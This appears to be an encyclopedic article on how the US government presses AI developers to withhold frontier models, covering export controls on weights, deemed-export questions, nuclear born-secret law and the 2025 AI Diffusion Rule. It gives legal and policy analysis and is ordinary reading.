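# National security pressure on AI developers to restrict release of frontier models

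## What governments can restrict, and why they want to

National security pressure on AI developers is the use of state power, from private requests to criminal law, to keep the most capable AI models away from people who would otherwise use them. This pressure falls on the few companies in the United States and China that produce nearly all frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

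*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the extension of American export law from chips to finished AI models. From October 2022, Washington tightened limits on the advanced chips that Chinese buyers could obtain. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended licensing requirements to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule within months. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

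### What a state can hold back, and from whom

Withholding a model means keeping the finished model, or some of its capabilities, from the public or from foreign users. A state can also intervene earlier by restricting research findings, the methods and results that others could use to build such a model. Researchers share findings in papers and talks and take them along when they change jobs, so a government that wants to stop their spread has to control speech and employment as well as products.

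Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download and nobody can recall. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights are the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself.

Most users of the leading American models have hosted access, meaning they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. A provider can end hosted access within hours. While access lasts, though, a developer can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes Anthropic's repeated warnings that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its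 models.

A government that objects to only some of a model's capabilities, such as writing working attack code, can press for limits on those alone. Developers enforce these limits by filtering questions and answers, and users look for ways around the filters, called jailbreaks. Whether a narrow limit is enough therefore depends on how well the filters resist jailbreaks, which the company and the government may dispute. Alternatively, a government may accept the release of the whole model and argue only about the date.

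A developer that withholds a model from the public can still release it to trusted partners, organisations allowed to use it before, or instead of, everyone else. Two recurring versions are government-first deployment, which gives state agencies the model before other users, and defence-only deployment, which limits it to people who protect systems, such as software maintainers and security teams.

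A state can instead exclude all foreigners. The American export law category of "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. The narrowest exclusion targets a rival state, usually through a list of countries, but it works only if the provider knows who its customers are. Nationality is hard to check online. In June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so an order about foreigners cut off Americans' access to both models too.

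### The instruments, in order of force

1. Informal request. Officials ask a company to delay or narrow a release. The company may lawfully refuse, and what weighs on it is the thought of what the officials might do next.
2. Contract leverage. The state is also a customer, and it can cancel a contract or shut a firm out of future ones. The company stays free to release its model but may lose the government's business. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a move that Rozenshtein calls legally dubious.
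3. Voluntary review. The developer lets the government test a model before release, and only its own agreement binds it. Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). A model that falls under this review is a covered frontier model.
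4. Licence requirement. An export control obliges a company to obtain a licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. A company that goes ahead without the licence breaks the law and risks administrative or criminal penalties.
5. Classification. The government makes information a state secret, and only cleared people may lawfully hold it. A company could then lose the right to show its own work to its own uncleared staff.

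In practice, the stronger instruments in this ranking make the weaker ones more effective. In late June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites that sequence as evidence that the review is voluntary in name only, even though the executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the mechanism it describes could work under any president.

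In its guidance to industry on ordinary export enforcement, BIS (2024) says it may ask a company to watch for a certain buyer and to refuse or suspend that buyer's order. A company that sells anyway, without resolving the warning sign, can expect BIS to count this against it in any later enforcement case.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction. BIS can do this without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. The letter can cover goods that previously needed no licence, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) explains. In 2022, chip companies received such letters before BIS issued its general rule on sales to China. Several parts of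 the regulations allow BIS to notify companies "individually by specific notice". Under the part on military intelligence, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement is close to a ban.

### Is a chat with a model an export?

In US law, "export" covers more than shipping goods abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, it includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can happen without anything being handed over. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a research laboratory in California, lists reading controlled plans and talking about them among its examples.

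These export controls do not cover published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is exempt if anyone can obtain it and is free to pass it on, whether through a library, an open conference or a public website. A neighbouring section exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Export law therefore does little to restrict AI research findings once they are public, and a developer that posts its model's weights for anyone to copy has a good claim that they are no longer controlled.

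If a colleague at an AI company gives a copy of controlled weights to a German engineer working in California on a temporary visa, that is probably a deemed export to Germany, though nothing has left the building. If she reads a public paper on how to train a model, that is not a deemed export. If she asks a hosted model to find the fault in a piece of code, the weights stay on the provider's servers and she receives a few paragraphs of text. Has the provider exported anything to Germany?

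A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether a foreign engineer's chat with a model counts as a release of technology under the deemed-export rule. The engineer never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The essay also points out that the rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why a chat should count as a release just because distillation is possible.

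The government can reply that giving users access to a model amounts to transferring it, because they can distill it. It can also argue that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some model output, such as instructions that would help build a cyberweapon. This argument applies much better to dangerous answers than to help with an engineer's bug.

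If the engineer flies home to Munich and logs in from there, the deemed-export rule no longer applies, and the question is whether the provider has sent anything abroad. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. It had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS introduced its own rule without the bill. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences where data centres abroad provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations.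 The new rule covers only rented chips, so it does not change the engineer's case.

### Three arguments for withholding

The argument for restriction with the longest record in AI policy is that it denies a rival the capability. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the chip rules with the stated aim of restricting China's ability to obtain "critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". Applied to models, the argument is that a system that can plan a cyberattack or speed up weapons research will do so for anyone who has it. Restriction can be worthwhile even if the rival builds its own version, because that takes time and chips.

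Another argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break in. If both get the model on the same day, attackers may strike before the flaws are fixed, because writing and installing repairs is slow. Giving the model to maintainers first would let them close the holes before everyone else can look for them. On this argument, the restriction should end once the repairs are in place. Models are already getting better at such attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to finishing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. By July, the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards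 off, were completing another such simulation six or seven times in ten.

The remaining argument is that the state should keep a military or intelligence advantage for itself by using the model while others cannot. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Keeping an advantage can conflict with helping defenders, because an intelligence service that learns of a flaw in an adversary's computers has a reason to leave it unrepaired, even if the same flaw exists in its own country's computers.

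Officials often make such arguments by presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. Scholars of international relations call this securitization, a term that does not imply the threat is false.

### Three arguments against

Critics respond first that rivals will acquire the same capabilities anyway. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, industry objected, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. AI models can spread too, because their weights are files that people can copy at almost no cost, and foreign developers can train their own. In July 2026, two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation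 (CAISI), jointly examined Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski interpret the results as showing that it trails closed models in cyber capabilities by a gap that is "real but narrowing".

Restrictions can also harm people on the government's own side. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two models in June 2026 without warning, and a hospital or ministry that cannot use the best defensive system still faces attackers who may have something close to it. A strict control on weights would also lock out the developer's foreign employees, including, Rozenshtein points out, some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Allies may also respond by building their own systems, as Europe did with its Galileo satellite navigation system despite decades of alliance with Washington.

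The last objection is that restrictions limit outside scrutiny, because independent researchers cannot test a model without access to it and the public cannot judge a restriction if the reasons for it are secret. Cooley contrasts the federal review, which uses classified benchmarks to decide which models it covers, with the European Union, which publishes its criteria. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed the framework for the review and declined to release it. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use such a system to favour one company over another, or to give one political party early access before an election. It accepts that a government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants disclosure, access to the courts and a role for Congress.

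### What each case can help to answer

Nuclear secrecy law raises the question of whether a state can classify ideas that private people work out for themselves. The 2025 export rule raises the more practical question of whether officials can license model weights as they license goods. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders and government agencies first, so the question there is how much repair work a head start makes possible. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raises the question of what happens when a government excludes all foreigners at once, and GPT-5.6 raises the question of how free a company is to decline a voluntary review.

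Dates and test scores from the months between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 show how long a lead lasts. Withholding models conflicts with another aim of American trade policy, which is for the world to run on American technology. BIS (2026) affirmed that aim in the same announcement that restricted remote use of chips. China's controls help show whether the pattern is peculiar to the United States, and the developers' commercial record helps show who else gains when a model stays secret. The most extreme possibility is that a government would hide the strongest models from nearly everyone, including most of its own officials. This possibility appears in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that capability rises far more quickly than before.

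## Classification: nuclear secrecy law and proposals to apply it to AI

Officials classify most American state secrets under an executive order that covers only information the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not apply to a technique that a company or a student works out independently. The Atomic Energy Act also covers private ideas, which is why people who discuss classifying AI usually have that law in mind.

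### Secret from the moment it exists

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002) explains that the Act kept the wartime bomb project's rigid controls on information. The Act named the protected category Restricted Data. The 1954 version defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the government removes data from the category when it finds that it can publish them "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

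Restricted Data is classified even if nobody has marked it as such, and no matter who thought of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule covers a Princeton undergraduate as much as a government laboratory. The undergraduate was John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. The government classified his work. Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to commit this crime.

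The case for this kind of secrecy is older than the Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how physicists around Leo Szilard began to withhold papers in 1940, before any law required it. One of the papers showed that graphite works well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Although the basic physics was public, withholding the correct graphite measurement may have kept them from discovering their error for the rest of the war.

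### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government sued under the Act to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, from publishing "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The article, by the freelance journalist Howard Morland, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had drawn on the open literature and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy protected nobody and only kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication.

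Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, worried that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not believe it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. The magazine said that anyone diligent could find the same facts. Warren answered that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, and he relied on the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the public literature did not reveal the design.

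Warren's deciding reason was a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. This reasoning is persuasive for hydrogen bombs, but it has no obvious limit, because a government that describes a large enough catastrophe can win even when the catastrophe is unlikely. Officials could make the same argument about an AI model.

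The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government dropped the case. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in November. The lawsuit had also confirmed to any foreign reader that Morland was broadly right.

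An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers take from that case the test of whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren thought that Morland's article met this test. No higher court ever ruled on the main question, so it remains open whether the Supreme Court would have agreed and whether the state can own a secret that a private person assembles from public facts. Mark and Scher know of no other case that has directly tested the born-secret rule.

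### Patents and ciphers

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private ideas, but only those that an inventor submits for a patent. If a defence agency finds that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office issues a secrecy order. Until the order ends, the office withholds the patent and the inventor may not reveal the invention. Most orders cover work done with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research group that obtains the figures from the Patent Office.

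The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 secrecy orders in force under the Invention Secrecy Act at the end of the 2017 fiscal year. The Patent Office had issued 132 new orders that year, 39 of them on inventions in which the government had no property interest, and had lifted 28. A year later the total was 5,792, which the Federation called the highest in more than two decades. Substrate Hub's *Patent Suppression Cross-Reference* lists 6,543 for 2025, but the same page assigns the 2017 count to 2018, so its figure needs checking against Patent Office data. An AI developer can easily avoid the Act by keeping a training method as a trade secret, because it then never files the patent application that would trigger a review.

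In 1978 the U.S. government put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors led by Carl Nicolai. Both men went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within the year. The cases drew attention in Congress, and the House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) treated patent secrecy, public cryptography and atomic data as parts of a single problem.

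The next dispute was over export law. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. Under the munitions rules of the time, he needed an export licence for the code. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules stopped him from teaching or publishing his own research without official permission. A district court agreed with him in 1996, and a Ninth Circuit panel did too in 1999. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. Before it could rule, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 to let people post most public encryption source code after notifying officials.

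Source code gained some protection as speech because people use it to explain ideas to each other. A cryptographer, for example, can read another's program and find the flaw in it. But code also makes machines do things, and the courts have let the government regulate that function. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that source code is protected expression, but that judges should still weigh what it can do. The Ninth Circuit panel did not extend its ruling to object code. Mark and Scher find that courts have since often upheld restrictions on software because they were convinced of the government's interest in what the software does. One court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

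Based on these cases, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss as they would any other technique. They expect much less protection for weights, which nobody reads number by number and which resemble object code. A secrecy law aimed at research would therefore restrict the part of AI with the best claim to be speech.

### Proposals to classify AI or nationalise it

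In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials, whom he did not name, had warned him against funding AI start-ups. He said he objected that the mathematics of AI was already taught everywhere, and they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

The officials' reported remark gets both the history and the law partly wrong. The foundations of nuclear physics were published before the war and remained public, although early secrecy extended well beyond weapons, since Restricted Data also covered energy production. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the authority to classify AI research. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance.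 Mark and Scher also consider the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its AI reporting rules, a poor basis for suppressing anything, because the act exists to secure supplies. The remark also conflicts with the administration's public record, since its telecommunications agency advised in July 2024 against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Andreessen may have reported the conversation accurately, but the officials could not have carried out the threat without Congress.

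Some proposals use the Manhattan Project as a model for scale but not for secrecy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across all kinds of mental work. It asked for multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies, so private companies would still do the work. President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but the mission aimed to apply AI to scientific research with help from national laboratories and private partners.

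The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, went further. It would have the Energy Department test advanced systems before deployment and draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill would not create a new class of secrets.

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government was more likely to take control of AI laboratories gradually than to seize them, adding oversight and security requirements as capabilities grew. Classification could also be introduced gradually. If a company builds a model under a defence contract, the resulting information is produced for the government, and the ordinary executive order on classified information can cover it without a new law. Federal AI policy already has one secret element, the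 classified benchmarks in the executive order of June 2026. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that that order invokes no statute.

The most developed case for a classification law comes from Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organisations. They want Congress to let agencies classify dangerous AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. They acknowledge that classifying research would not by itself stop anyone from publishing it, so the government would have to go to court and meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Writing in September 2025, they doubted that speculative risks would meet that test, because judges in the nuclear cases had evidence of what the bomb could do. The simulated network attacks that models completed in 2026 would give government lawyers more evidence, but those results concern finished models. The government would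 still have to tie the harm to a particular piece of research.

The slow pace of federal rulemaking is another obstacle. Ordinary rules go through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, and a second review of up to 90 days, so a list of secret techniques could be eight months out of date when it took effect. Mark and Scher propose that Congress exempt the agency from these steps, which would also remove most of the public's chance to object.

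They expect a licensing system for releasing models to fare better in court. Judges accept licences that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions come promptly, a court can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. The Supreme Court has also accepted less proof of danger in related cases. In 2010 it upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without evidence that the groups were about to attack. A government that wants to hold back a model therefore has a legal reason to prefer licences to classification.

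Existing law may already cover AI answers that explain how to build a nuclear weapon. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model giving such an answer may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources as Morland did. A provider that hosts its model can filter these answers, so perhaps only the answers are secret. But if users can extract the information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be born secret, and the developer might not know it. A company that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would find it harder to deny that it had reason to believe the information was dangerous. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for testing, though they doubt whether restricting information is the right tool at all.

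### How well the nuclear analogy fits

The injunction failed because the hydrogen bomb secret was short enough to fit in a letter to a senator. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which no newspaper can print and no employee can memorise. A rival who trains a model from scratch will not arrive at the same weights either. In this respect weights are easier to guard than the bomb's design was, but their theft would be worse. A country that read Morland's article still had to build the bomb, whereas a country that steals weights has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it.

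Training methods are more like the secret in Morland's article, because they travel with the people who know them and other teams working on the same problem may find them anyway. A classification scheme would have to control this kind of knowledge, which leaks most easily. The graphite case still offers some support for attempting this, because the withheld result only had to stay secret until a rival committed to a worse choice. That is harder to arrange in a field where laboratories compare results every few months.

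Nuclear secrecy also worked alongside a physical barrier. Warren could write that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in the basement because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, hard to make and easy for governments to watch. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent, so the barrier is real for training the largest models. But chips are commercial products with many ordinary uses, and people smuggle them. American prosecutors broke up one network that had shipped at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Smaller open-weight models run on consumer hardware. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, whereas a bomb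 always requires fissile material. Gomes proposes building controls into the chips, with an international body to oversee them, which is closer to how governments track uranium than to how they classify ideas.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is who develops and owns them. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb, the plants that made its fuel and the laboratories that designed it, so secrecy mainly bound its own employees and contractors. AI belongs to companies that sell it to the public. Private investment in the field passed $100 billion in 2024, and investors expect a return from sales. A state that classified a leading model would have to compensate investors or fight them in court. It would also be telling the company to hide something that foreign competitors may be about to publish.

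### Hiring, publication and outside testing

A security clearance normally requires American citizenship. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a classification order would immediately cut them off from their own projects. Export controls on weights would have a similar effect, as Rozenshtein pointed out, but foreign engineers barred from the weights could still discuss methods with colleagues. A born-secret rule would make even those discussions illegal. Some researchers would take what they already know to laboratories abroad, helping the rivals the United States meant to slow.

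Applying this approach to AI would also affect universities, because the Atomic Energy Act covers academics, while export law largely exempts research that scientists intend to publish. Anyone whose work came close to classified subjects would have to ask permission before writing, perhaps without being allowed to know exactly what is classified. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article by Bethe in *Scientific American*, and the magazine burned 3,000 printed copies. In the *Progressive* case, the judge issued a later opinion that was itself classified, so the defendants could not read the ruling against them.

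Secrecy of this kind also leaves mistakes uncorrected. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1953, newspapers called it a hydrogen bomb. It was a boosted fission weapon, but American scientists who knew the difference could not tell the public. In AI, independent researchers who find faults in models would lose access unless they obtained clearances, and they could not warn users about the faults. The 1954 Act also bars exchanges of Restricted Data with other countries unless the law authorises them, and a similar rule for AI would require a special agreement before Britain's testers could examine a classified American model.

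Cleared testing is useful because a company's own staff are not allowed to know real weapon designs, so they cannot easily check whether its model reveals them. Anthropic has therefore worked with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts can judge the model's answers. This arrangement keeps the dangerous facts secret and leaves the rest of the model open to other testers.

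## The 2025 export rule on model weights

The American government's first general rule on AI models came from export law rather than secrecy law. A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and added the weights of the most capable closed models to the export control list under a new category, 4E091. No earlier American rule had listed model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and by then a new administration had decided not to enforce it.

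### Why open weights stayed outside

US policymakers had debated open-weight models over the previous year. The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill of May 2024, would have given BIS explicit power to control exports of AI systems. A committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to leave them alone for the time being and keep watching for new risks.

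BIS cited the NTIA report when it left open-weight models out of the rule. A developer could therefore publish a model's weights for anyone to download, including foreign militaries, but might need a licence to send the same weights privately to a company in Warsaw. This follows from the old exemption for published information. The exemption is a limited loophole because companies that have spent heavily on a closed model rarely want to give it away.

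### A threshold that open models could raise

Category 4E091 covered a closed model if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, says BIS considered the amount of computing used in training a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. A developer knows this amount without testing the model, but the proxy becomes less accurate as better algorithms achieve more with the same computing.

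BIS also let published models raise the threshold. A closed model was exempt from the control if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on a range of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or that number, whichever was larger.

Suppose a closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If matching the best open model would take 10^26, the closed model's weights need a licence. If someone then publishes an open model that would take 4 × 10^26 to match, the closed model's weights no longer need one, although the closed model is as capable as before. The rule did not limit who could publish the better model, so a Chinese developer could have lifted an American control by posting its own weights. If BIS had been enforcing the rule when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American companies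 could, roughly speaking, have exported any closed model no better than K3.

This is sensible because restricting exports of a model that is worse than one available as a free download protects nobody. But C is an estimate that depends on the choice of benchmarks. Developers could make the estimate themselves or ask BIS to confirm that a model fell below the threshold.

Without a further limit, a company could also have taken an open model, trained it much further in private and claimed the exemption for the result. A closed model built on an open one therefore came under control if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. The percentage sets the limit when the total is above 10^26 operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that BIS also extended the control to foreign-made weights. This applied when a developer abroad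 had trained the model on chips under American control.

### One model in several data centres

By default, exporting the weights of a controlled model to any country required a licence. But BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 close allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, lists these allies. For example, an American developer that wanted a copy of its model closer to European customers could send the weights without a licence to a German company's data centre in Germany, provided that the site met certain security conditions.

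The developer then wants a copy in Poland, which belongs to NATO and the European Union but was not among the 18. If an American cloud company owns the Polish data centre, the exception still applies, with the same security conditions. If a Polish company owns it, the developer needs a licence, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The Polish company would get the same treatment if its data centre were in Frankfurt. The owner's headquarters mattered more than the location of the machines, although the exception was never available in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

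BIS placed no new restriction on hosted access, so a hospital in Warsaw could still use the model over the internet. BIS also waived the licence for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allies, so a German engineer permanently employed by a Californian laboratory could have worked on the weights. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Khawam discusses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), had neither allowance.

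### Guarding a file

The security conditions for storing weights abroad were due to apply from 15 January 2026. As worded, the exception applied them to the German site as well as the Polish one, though BIS justified them mainly by the danger in other, riskier places. Outside assessors had to certify each data centre every year against the federal standard for highly sensitive government data. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country.

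Other conditions dealt with theft over the network. Operators had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. For every connection that could give access to the weights, they had to work out the rate of outgoing data that legitimate use required and cap the connection at that rate. If a thief could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, operators had to reduce the connection to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. A thief could extract a two-terabyte model in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home connection, so the stricter requirement would have applied to almost any busy link.

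These precautions may have been the most useful part of the weights control. The licence requirement mostly forbade sales to Chinese firms that American companies already avoided, because the weights of their best models are their most valuable property. The storage rules would have forced the companies to pay for protection they might otherwise have put off.

### The case for the rule and the complaints about it

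The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that every export of a frontier model, even to a trusted ally, creates another place from which someone could steal it. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips that they could not obtain directly. BIS thought the danger was greater with weights than with chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. It relied on intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. These assessments were judgements about potential misuse rather than reports of actual misuse. BIS also hoped that a slower spread would give developers time to understand each generation of models and build safeguards.

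BIS built many exceptions into its worldwide licence requirement because it did not want to confine the technology to the United States. It accepted that foreign companies might find uses that American ones would miss, and that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve customers well.

The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reports that many American technology companies had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm their businesses. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed it as soon as it was announced, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

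Nvidia had far more at stake in the limits on chips than in category 4E091. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries: 18 allies, which could buy chips almost freely; arms-embargoed states such as China and Russia, which could not buy them; and most of the rest of the world, which faced caps. The default cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The cap therefore allowed a country roughly 50,000 H100s over three years. A country could get more by reaching an agreement with the US government, and approved data-centre companies had separate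 allowances.

This meant that sellers had to turn away paying customers in friendly countries, who might then look for another supplier. The objection is weaker against the weights control because it exempted hosted access, which is what closed developers mainly sell.

### Twenty-two months on the books

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, instructed officials not to. The department called this a "rescission", and Akin's title and Nextgov's headline mistakenly date the repeal to 2025. An agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS still planned to formalise the step in the Federal Register, the government's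 official journal, and to issue a replacement.

The web version of the press release, dated 13 May, said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF, dated 12 May, said that it had "initiated" one. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to decide whether the press release was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce told the GAO in January 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished repealing it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, the GAO agreed that the repeal was still only a plan, but found that the blanket refusal to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule counted as a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

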